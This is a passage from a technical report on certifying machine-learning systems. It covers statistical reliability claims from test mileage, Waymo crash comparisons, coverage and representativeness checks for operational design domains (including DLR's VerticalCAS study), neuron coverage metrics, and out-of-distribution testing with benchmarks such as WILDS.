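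The method also requires a great deal of driving once there have been deaths. Suppose a fleet has had 43 fatal crashes and the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is 20% below that of human drivers. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand would require 6.4 billion miles. Conservative inference requires 79 billion, even with the same 90% starting confidence. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that a system is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because the assessor's stated beliefs give no basis for one.

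Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that a set of beliefs is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst case for "the failure rate is below p" differs from the worst case for "the next million uses will all succeed". An applicant who reuses the worst case for one claim to assess another will get a result that is too favourable.

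*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the method to plan a gradual launch. The operator starts on a small scale to limit the risk while evidence is scarce, and expands as the record of safe operation grows. This partly answers the objection that the evidence comes after the decision, because the authority can make a series of smaller decisions.

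### When use differs from the test

All of these calculations assume that the system will meet conditions in use as often as it met them in the test. The frequencies of the different conditions make up its operational profile. Write wᵢ for the share of test miles driven in condition i, and λᵢ for the failure rate in that condition. The test puts a bound only on the weighted average:

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + w₃λ₃ + …

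Suppose a car has driven 3 million miles without a failure, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one failure per million miles. Only 0.1% of those miles, or 3,000, were in heavy rain, so the bound for heavy rain alone is 3/3,000, or one failure per thousand miles. The company then moves the car to a city where 5% of the miles are in heavy rain. The test results are consistent with a failure rate there of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 50 per million miles, which is 50 times the bound on the certificate.

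In general, the applicant has to multiply the old bound by the largest factor by which any condition's share has grown, which here is 50 (5% divided by 0.1%). This assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If a condition never occurred in the test, the factor is infinite and the test gives no bound. More than a third of Waymo's driverless miles up to March 2026 were in Phoenix, a desert city, and those miles are weak evidence of how its cars would handle flooded streets in San Antonio or Atlanta.

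Tests may also not be independent. If a fault appears whenever a certain junction is wet, a thousand drives through it in one dry week are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

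When a car moves to a new city or gets a software update, the assessor must work out how much of its old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues calculate this for a car that has completed the 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million more. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required, because the assessor had direct evidence about the car's safety in the first city but has only a weaker belief that the second is no worse. The same figures apply to a software update, since the updated car is strictly a different system.

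Strigini, whom Jones quotes, accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. He still thinks the calculation is useful because it shows the most an applicant could claim. If 10 million miles are too few to support a claim under constant conditions, they are also too few when conditions change.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

A test log can also show how much remains unseen. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual condition, and the system meets each at random, on average once per million hours. After a million hours of testing, the chance that it has not yet met a particular kind is e⁻¹, or about 0.368, so about 368 kinds are still unseen. At that point, the system will meet a new kind about once every 2,700 hours.

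In practice, nobody knows how many kinds exist or how common they are. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets round this by using only the kinds that the test has met exactly once:

rate of meeting new kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (hours of testing)

To see why it works, suppose a kind occurs at rate r and the test lasts T hours. The chance of meeting that kind exactly once is rT · e⁻ʳᵀ. Its expected contribution to the rate of new kinds after the test is its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still unseen, or r · e⁻ʳᵀ. The first expression is T times the second for any r, so the same is true when each is summed over all kinds. In the example, about 368 kinds will have appeared exactly once, and dividing 368 by a million hours again gives one new kind per 2,700 hours.

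The estimate gives the rate of surprises, which could be the same for a few fairly common unseen kinds as for a huge number of very rare ones. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the next kind will be. Like the other calculations, it depends on the operational profile staying the same. It also depends on how finely engineers sort their log. If they enter "sofa in lane" and "mattress in lane" separately, they will have more kinds seen once than if they enter both as "object in lane". An authority would have to fix the categories before the test to prevent an applicant from lowering the estimate by merging them.

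In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed why this rate matters by comparing two worlds in which a driverless car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. In the first there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the car has met each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers have fixed them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those reduces the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

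Koopman's second world has a heavy tail, meaning there are so many kinds of very rare event that together they account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that simply driving, finding failures and fixing them could fail under such a distribution. Whether real roads are like this is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

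The Good–Turing count, which is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, could help answer this question. Both test logs would contain about 1,000 failures, so the failure rate alone could not distinguish the two cases. But almost no kind of failure would appear exactly once in the first log, while about 990 would in the second. An authority that receives only the number of failures per mile cannot see this difference, so it should also ask how many kinds of failure occurred only once.

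### What robotaxi crash records can settle

Driverless taxis now provide a real test of these methods. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas. This outside study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

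Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes as ones where a person would have called, including the doubtful cases.

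Waymo's own comparison uses outcomes that are easier to identify, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It adjusts the human rates to reflect where in each city Waymo's cars drive most. Both comparisons leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of fault. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
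| Crash that a person would report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% (77–86%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% (82–99%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate. They follow from its crash counts if one treats the human rate as exact.

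For ordinary crashes and injuries, this is strong evidence. The two methods give similar results, with the IIHS study finding 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 73%. The main weakness is that both comparisons rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. No other company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, so the results do not apply to other driverless cars.

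Estimates for categories with fewer crashes are less certain. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure rested on three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record has 9 crashes in which a cyclist was injured, compared with 56 expected at the human rate. For serious injuries and deaths combined, the published figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate. That difference is convincing despite the small count, but a few misclassified cases would matter, and Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it has the police report.

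Neither source settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet of average human drivers would have expected only 1.1 over Waymo's distance and would have had about a one in three chance of none. (The rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every driver involved in a fatal crash.)

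Whether 220 million miles are enough to show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is below the human rate depends on how many of its 3 most serious crashes were fatal. Waymo's main tables do not separate deaths from serious injuries. The 95% upper bound is about 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the 3 were fatal, which is below the human rate, and about 3.5 if all of them were, which is above it.

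The record is even weaker for rare conditions. Only 2 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, but nobody has published how many miles Waymo drove on wet roads, so there is no wet-road crash rate. None of the cities in Waymo's data has much snow. Some failures don't count as crashes. An opinion article in Streetsblog lists robotaxis that block emergency responders or pass school buses, and the two empty cars caught in San Antonio's floods added nothing to any injury rate. To use such a record for certification, an authority would need the mileage in each listed condition, including those in which nothing went wrong.

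## Checking that the tests cover the stated conditions

Even a very long test may miss some of the conditions on the applicant's list, so the assessor also has to check which conditions the tests reached. The usual method is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals, called bins. For example, rain might have one bin for 0 to 2 mm per hour and another for 2 to 4. A combination takes one bin from each parameter, and coverage is the share of the required combinations that contain at least one test:

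coverage = (required combinations with at least one test) / (all required combinations)

The test data are complete if the coverage is 1. They are representative if each combination's share of the tests, qᵢ, is close to the share the applicant specified, pᵢ. A set of tests can have either property without the other. In the invented example below, two applicants each test a flood detector on 500 scenes.

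| Combination | Specified share | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no standing water | 75% | 125 | 375 |
| Night, no standing water | 24% | 125 | 120 |
| Day, standing water | 0.9% | 125 | 5 |
| Night, standing water | 0.1% | 125 | 0 |

Set A is complete but far from representative. Set B matches the specified shares about as well as 500 scenes can, but it has no flooded street at night. A random sample of 500 scenes has a 61% chance of missing that combination.

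Set B suits the calculations in the previous section, which assume that each condition is as frequent in the test as in use. Set A is much better for finding out whether the detector works on a flooded street at night. It can also give an overall failure rate if the applicant weights the failure rate in each combination by that combination's specified share.

### What EASA asks for

EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not say what level is necessary. To assess completeness, it suggests dividing the input space into boxes, one for each combination of bins, and counting the data points in each box. It expects the assessment to need several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert judgement. To assess representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude or image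 brightness. It advises applicants to set the requirements for the method first, so that they cannot pick whichever test their data happen to pass.

Coverage is harder to check for images because, as EASA notes, nobody can codify every possible background. A set of runway photographs may have the right mix of altitudes and brightness and still show the wrong surroundings. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a two-year research project, offers a grid to help applicants choose among methods for checking completeness and representativeness.

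When the applicant measures the network's performance, EASA expects the tests to cover all pairs of ODD parameters, which is much less than all combinations of them.

### How quickly combinations multiply

An ODD with 20 parameters and 10 bins for each has 10²⁰ combinations. At a million tests per second, running them all would take about 3 million years. Merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, reduces the number of combinations, but even 10 parameters would leave 10 billion.

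Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests than covering every full combination of bins. In pairwise testing, every pair of bins from two different parameters must occur together in at least one test. In t-way testing, the same applies to every combination of bins from t different parameters. With 20 parameters, each test covers 190 pairs of bins.

| Requirement | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
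|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 19,000 | Between 100 and about 1,000 |
| Every group of three | 1,140,000 | Between 1,000 and about 14,000 |
| All 20 parameters together | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

Covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, because any two parameters have 100 combinations and each test covers only one of them. The upper limit of about 1,000 comes from choosing tests at random. Each random test has a 1 in 100 chance of including a given pair, so after about 1,000 tests the expected number of missing pairs is below one, which means that at least one set of that size covers every pair.

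Pairwise testing would have included a test of deep water on a 40 mph road, the combination in which Waymo's car failed in San Antonio, if the list had included both conditions. However, it can easily miss a failure that occurs only in deep water on a fast road in the dark. A set of 200 tests can include at most 200 of the 1,000 combinations of values for any three parameters, so it misses at least 80% of them. Pairwise testing works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. That is harder to assume for a neural network than for ordinary code, because the network's output depends on all its inputs at once.

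*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes an earlier framework, CACTus, which used combinatorial testing and expert judgement to reduce an ODD to a manageable set of scenarios. CACTus did not measure whether those scenarios were representative.

### A completeness check on a collision-avoidance adviser

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) require every combination, not just every pair, and try to shorten the list by removing combinations that don't matter. They applied this to VerticalCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance adviser, using somewhat different ranges from those given earlier to suit simulations they had already run.

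| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after fixing two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 1,500 ft above or below | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | Up to 3,200 ft/min, up or down | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | Up to 3,200 ft/min, up or down | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

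They then applied two physical constraints. The first is an altitude bound. Two aircraft can come dangerously close only if they can close the vertical gap to 100 feet in the time left. If the other aircraft flies level, the gap can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that matters, in feet, is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ)

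With ten seconds left, for example, the researchers drop every combination with a gap of more than 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range of altitudes matters.

The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the adviser's own aircraft is below the other and descending, or above it and climbing. Together the constraints leave 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than before. One can calculate the effect of each from the bin sizes. The altitude constraint removes 39,168 combinations and leaves 152,832. The constraint on diverging encounters then removes exactly half of the remaining combinations, which is about two thirds of the total reduction.

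The researchers compared this list with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, which they had not designed for coverage. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) but only 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.62%). The method's most useful output is the list of the 74,415 combinations still missing. Engineers can turn each one into a new simulation and repeat the check until none remain.

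### Whether the removed combinations were safe to remove

Stefani and colleagues write that their physical constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. An assessor should question this claim, because an applicant can raise the coverage figure by removing combinations as well as by testing them.

They fix the previous advisory because it is meant to keep the advice steady and does not describe the aircraft's positions. But it is one of the network's inputs, and the right advice may depend on it. If the adviser has just told the pilot to descend, an order to climb means reversing a manoeuvre, so a test after "clear of conflict" shows little about the same encounter after "descend". If the previous advisory is fixed, an applicant could report full coverage after testing only one of its nine values in each position.

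They fix the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft flew level in all the simulations, but the ODD also includes aircraft that climb and descend. Full coverage of the shorter list would therefore support a certificate only for encounters with aircraft in level flight. The existing data cover at most 9 × 6,455 = 58,095 combinations, or about 0.1% of the original list.

The altitude bound is sound as long as the other aircraft stays level. The researchers point out that if both aircraft can climb or descend, the gap can shrink twice as fast. With ten seconds left, the bound rises from 633 feet to 1,167, so an encounter with a gap of 1,000 feet goes back on the list. The bound would then exclude about 10% of the combinations of altitude and time instead of 20%.

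The rule on diverging encounters is the hardest to defend, because it depends on the aircraft continuing to diverge. Suppose the adviser's aircraft is 300 feet below the other and descending slowly, with 20 seconds left. A climb at 1,200 feet per minute covers 300 feet in 15 seconds, so the pilot has time to reverse the descent and bring the aircraft together. The altitude bound keeps this encounter on the list because it allows for such changes. A faulty adviser could also cause the reversal by ordering a climb when it should have given no instruction, and dropping diverging encounters would leave that mistake untested. A cautious authority would accept the altitude bound for level traffic and reject the rule on diverging encounters, which leaves 152,832 combinations instead of 76,416.

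Engineers can check this adviser's networks at every grid point, so they have little need to remove combinations. The shorter list matters more when each test is a full flight simulation, or when the ODD has many more parameters. For such cases, Stefani and colleagues would also let applicants drop combinations of negligible probability if the authority agrees. An authority should be slow to agree, since ordinary testing is most likely to miss rare combinations.

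### Why a standard test fails on a large data set

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a companion study by largely the same DLR team, deals with representativeness. It starts with the chi-squared test, one of those that EASA suggests. With n rows of data, the test compares the observed count in each bin, Qᵢ, with the expected count, n · pᵢ:

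χ² = Σ (Qᵢ − n · pᵢ)² / (n · pᵢ)

If χ² exceeds a critical value, the tester concludes that the data do not follow the specified distribution. But χ² grows with the number of rows even if the proportions stay the same. Suppose the applicant specifies that half the encounters should come from above, and the actual share is 50.2%. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.016, far below the critical value of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows, it is about 31.5, so the data fail the test even though the difference has no practical importance.

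The DLR researchers found the same problem with the time to closest approach. Their simulations produced the nearly uniform distribution they were aiming for, but the test rejected it however many bins they used. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, and successive snapshots of one simulated encounter are not, which probably makes the problem worse.

On small data sets the test has the opposite fault of being too lenient. With 100 rows, a split of 55 to 45 gives a χ² of only 1 and passes. An applicant can therefore improve the chance of passing by collecting less data.

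### Measuring the size of a mismatch

The study therefore uses two measures of how large the difference is. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions match:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For test set A in the flood example, this gives

D = 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.25) + 0.24 · ln(0.24/0.25) + 0.009 · ln(0.009/0.25) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.25) ≈ 0.78

An empty bin would make D infinite, so the researchers give each empty bin a share of one in a million. With that adjustment, D for test set B is about 0.006.

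The other measure is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of the number of rows:

V = √(χ² / n)

V is about 8.3 for set A and 0.03 for set B.

EASA sets no limits for either measure, so the researchers chose their own. They rate D as excellent below 0.05 and as a fail at 0.50 or above. For V, the limits are 0.10 and 0.40, which they adapted from general statistical conventions for small and large effects. They describe these limits as engineering guidance, and nobody has yet tied them to the harm a mismatch could cause.

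By these limits, set B is excellent on both measures even though it has no flooded street at night. A combination with a specified share of 0.1% hardly affects either measure, however dangerous it is. The study partly guards against this by requiring at least one data point in every bin of a parameter before D and V count. But it applies the rule to one parameter at a time. Set B would pass because it includes night scenes and scenes with standing water, so only the completeness check would find the missing combination.

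The researchers check representativeness before completeness, because adding data to correct the frequencies changes which combinations are covered. But adding rare combinations to complete the coverage also changes the frequencies, so it seems simpler to keep two test sets, one for each purpose, or to weight the results.

### The altitude result

Two of the vertical adviser's parameters gave very different results. The last row of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

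| | Relative altitude | Time to closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | Normal | Uniform |
| Bins with at least one data point | 89.65% | 100% |
| KL divergence | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.0002 (excellent) |
| Cramér's V, as published | 0.1682 (good) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Cramér's V, by the formula above | About 1.7 (fail) | About 0.01 (excellent) |

In this study, the operational design domain (ODD) extended to 2,800 feet above and below the other aircraft. The altitude data reach nearly 90% of the bins but don't match the target frequencies. Most of the data lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target distribution is spread across the whole range.

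It is less clear why the two measures disagree. The researchers attribute the disagreement to empty bins, which generally inflate the KL divergence and affect V less, but this cannot explain these figures. If V were really 0.1682 by the printed formula, the share of data in any band of altitudes could differ from the target by at most 8.4 percentage points, and the researchers describe a much larger mismatch.

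The disagreement is probably due to scaling. According to the study's discussion, V also corrects for the "degrees of freedom", which is the number of bins minus one, or 99 here. Removing that correction multiplies V by √99, or about 10, which raises the altitude result from 0.1682 to about 1.7, a clear fail. An authority should therefore not treat 0.1682 as a pass. Either way, altitude fails the study's own rule because some of its bins are empty.

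A fail on altitude doesn't necessarily mean the data are bad, either. The researchers had no operational data for the target, so they chose a broad normal distribution based on expert knowledge. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the target may be further from reality than the data are. Comparing data with the specified frequencies shows little unless the applicant has evidence for those frequencies.

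### How the earlier ForMuLA project did it

EASA had already tried such checks with Collins Aerospace. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) concerns a neural network that estimates how much useful life is left in mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than bad advice to a pilot.

To check completeness, the project divided the ODD into subspaces and checked that each contained enough examples. This is better than requiring only a single data point, as the DLR method does. But Stefani and colleagues report that the project demonstrated the check only on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye and did not specify how finely to divide the ODD. The DLR method gives a number that an assessor can recalculate and a list of what is missing.

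For representativeness, the project compared the durations of flight phases with specified normal distributions, using chi-squared and three similar tests. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that data could fail even when they visibly matched the target, that changing the significance level could change the result, and that small counts made the chi-squared test less reliable. The test therefore caused trouble in both projects, in one because there was too little data and in the other because there was too much.

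### Measuring coverage inside the network

All these checks count external conditions. Some researchers have instead tried to replace structural coverage, including the MC/DC used for ordinary aircraft software, with measures of what happens inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Because of the threshold, a single test does not automatically give full coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. The researchers took such differences as a sign that neuron coverage shows how comprehensive a test is.

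Later versions measure coverage more finely. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one, DeepGauge, which records the range of each neuron's output during training and divides it into sections. DeepGauge then counts how many sections the tests reach and checks whether any test pushes a neuron's output outside its range.

Certifiers need to know whether tests with higher coverage find more faults, and most of the evidence suggests that they do not. The 2019 study found only a limited link between coverage and a network's robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and several finer measures with the number of faults that different selections of tests revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *D-Score* (2023) cites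 earlier findings that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. This may be because the easiest way to activate an idle neuron is often to distort an image until it no longer resembles anything the system will encounter.

In the Collins Aerospace slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) rejects structural coverage for neural networks altogether. For some simple systems, Cofer suggests covering the ODD at high resolution instead.

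Two papers from 2022 partly defend coverage measures. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues studied test generators that search for inputs that raise coverage. Earlier work had found these less effective than generators that use the network's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. But retraining networks on the failures found by the gradient method did not repair those found by the coverage method, so the coverage method seems to find failures that the gradient method misses. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* suggests that a nuanced view of coverage measures can help developers understand and debug a network.

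This defence supports using neuron coverage to look for failures. An authority would need evidence that an applicant has tested enough, and the defence does not support using a high score as that evidence.

### What a covered bin leaves open

Coverage of the stated conditions has a similar limit. Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered once a single data point falls in it, even if the network gave the wrong answer. An applicant could therefore reach 100% coverage with a network that failed in every bin. They say that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They cite an older model of software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these requirements.

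Even a correct answer is weak evidence about the rest of the bin. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95% in that bin, at 95% confidence. The applicant would need about 300 randomly chosen tests in the bin without a failure to lower that bound to 1%. Doing this for all 76,416 combinations on the DLR list would take about 23 million tests. The VerticalCAS networks could complete that many quickly, and formal proofs can sometimes cover every point in a bin, but a fleet of robotaxis could not drive 300 times through every combination of its conditions.

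An authority should therefore ask for the coverage figure and the number of tests and failures in each bin. It also needs to know how much the tests within a bin differ. In the VerticalCAS study, two points in the same bin differ by at most 30 feet in altitude, 200 feet per minute in vertical rate and one second in time, though they may also differ in the variables that the researchers fixed. The flood detector's bin for standing water at night includes both a shallow puddle under a street lamp and an unlit flooded underpass, and a test on the puddle is enough to cover the bin.

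## Testing on data unlike the training data

A covered bin shows that the tests included a condition, but the test data may still come from the same source as the training data. If the flood detector's developer took every photograph from the same three cars, the tests could fill every bin without showing how the detector would perform with another car's camera. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set differs from the training data in a way the applicant has chosen, but for certification it should stay inside the operational design domain (ODD).

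### Building the test set

The applicant first decides whether the test data should differ from the training data in place, date, equipment, weather or people. The choice should depend on how customers will use the system. A company that wants to sell a tumour detector to new hospitals should test it at hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. A company that wants to leave a network unchanged for five years should train it on older data and test it on newer data. *Wild-Time* (2022) provides seven datasets for studying shifts over time.

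The next step is to hold out whole groups instead of random rows. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) does this for most of its ten datasets. One of them, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to identify those that show a tumour. According to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the images come from only 50 slides at five hospitals, so each slide supplies about 9,000 of them. If a developer held out a random tenth of the images for testing, almost every test image would come from a slide that also supplied thousands of training images. WILDS instead uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for tuning and the fifth for the test. Developers need unfamiliar data to choose between versions of a model, and if they used the test hospital for this, it would no longer be unfamiliar.

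The number of groups matters more than the number of images. The fifth hospital supplies 85,054 images but counts as only one observation about how the system performs at new hospitals. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, if a system passes at all n hospitals tested, the share of hospitals where it would fail could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% with ten hospitals, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. The calculation assumes that the test hospitals are a random sample of future customers, and hospitals that volunteer for trials probably aren't.

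Before seeing any results, the applicant should fix the pass mark and any cut-off on the network's output. The applicant should then report the result for the worst group as well as the average. A network tested on the WILDS benchmark, which flags toxic online comments, was right on 92.2% of comments overall but on only 56.0% in the worst demographic group. The groups need a minimum size because a small group can score badly by chance. With 20 groups of 50 cases each and a true accuracy of 90% in all of them, the worst group would typically score about 82%.

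The assessor should keep a test set that the developer never sees. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify a model before deployment.

### Real shifts, artificial distortions and new classes

WILDS uses shifts that arise naturally. The table gives some of its original results for networks with standard training.

| Task | What differs in the test | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
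| Identify animals in photographs (macro F1) | Cameras in new places | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours (accuracy) | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Find wheat heads (accuracy) | Fields in other regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use (accuracy in the worst region) | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete code (accuracy on method and class names) | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

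Macro F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and counts every species equally.

For wheat and land use, the "familiar" figure comes from a network that trained partly on data like the test data. Koh and colleagues prefer this comparison because the new data may be harder for any network, as densely planted wheat is. A developer can therefore use the gap between the columns to estimate how much more varied training data might help. An authority should care more about the last column, since accuracy for patients at the new hospital is 70.3% whatever the reason.

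These results show that shifts can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do. Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops and left out others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, where the drop was small.

Newer results show progress on some of these tasks. A later version of WILDS added unlabelled data but kept the labelled data and metrics, so old and new scores are comparable. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) starts from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. Its best method scores 49.6 on familiar cameras and 38.1 on new ones, and reaches 42.8% in the worst region for land use. This version of CLIP is small by current standards, so stronger models may do better. The standard method for tumours is still much less accurate at unfamiliar hospitals. *Transfer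 Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* retrained that network and got 96.6% at familiar hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others.

Real data from new places take time to collect, so many developers distort the images they already have. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 effects, such as fog and noise, to a standard set of small photographs. An applicant can increase the fog step by step until the network fails, but someone still has to determine how the artificial fog compares with real fog. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) provides a partial measure by checking whether each distortion changes human viewers' accuracy.

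Robustness to artificial distortions sometimes carries over to real ones. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training with artificial blur helped with real blurry photographs. But they also cite models that withstood distortions and then did badly on a different dataset, and a method that made networks more robust on a standard set of photographs but less robust on satellite images.

In a new-class test, the images show things the network has no label for. The system should flag these images, so developers measure how well a score for unfamiliarity separates them from familiar ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random new-class image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

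A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), detection improved as accuracy on familiar images rose to about 76%, the level of a standard network, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Tests can also overstate how well a detector works. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that a detector fitted on samples from the same new-class dataset used to test it partly learns to recognise that dataset instead of novelty. Testing on datasets left entirely out of the fitting reveals that this inflates the detector's scores. Fitting on more datasets reduced the inflation, which was still falling when the benchmarks had no more datasets to add.

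### Whether familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

An applicant might hope to skip much of this work by showing excellent accuracy on familiar data. There is some support for this in Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data. They put the accuracies through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models then lay close to a straight line:

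Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

For the satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. It explained 99.6% when the familiar data was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the unfamiliar data was a second test set that researchers had gathered in the same way. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was usually lower, but a model that did better on familiar data reliably did better on unfamiliar data too. This helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't remove the need for an OOD test, because nobody can find a and b without unfamiliar data.

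The relation also fails for some shifts, including the one between hospitals in Camelyon17. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A buyer at the new hospital could therefore learn almost nothing about how well a model would work there from its accuracy at familiar hospitals.

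One reason for such failures is that a network may learn a shortcut. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a small example in which an object's shape predicts its label with about 85% accuracy. The object's colour matches the label 98% of the time in the training data but only 2% of the time in the test data. An ordinary model relied mostly on colour, so its accuracy fell from near 99% in training to 14% in the test. A model that used only shape got about 85% on both. Anyone who compared the two models only by their accuracy on data like the training data would have chosen the one that did worse when the colours changed.

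Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual positive relation between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight-line relation is partly a product of the benchmarks. If shortcuts still work after the data shifts, models that use them will do well on both the original and the shifted data, so a benchmark that yields a neat line is a poor test of whether models rely on shortcuts.

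An average can also hide the reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 1,800 models that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Across all the images from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the models' accuracy there and their accuracy at familiar hospitals was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of images with the lowest correlation and found one with 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60, meaning that models that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on those images.

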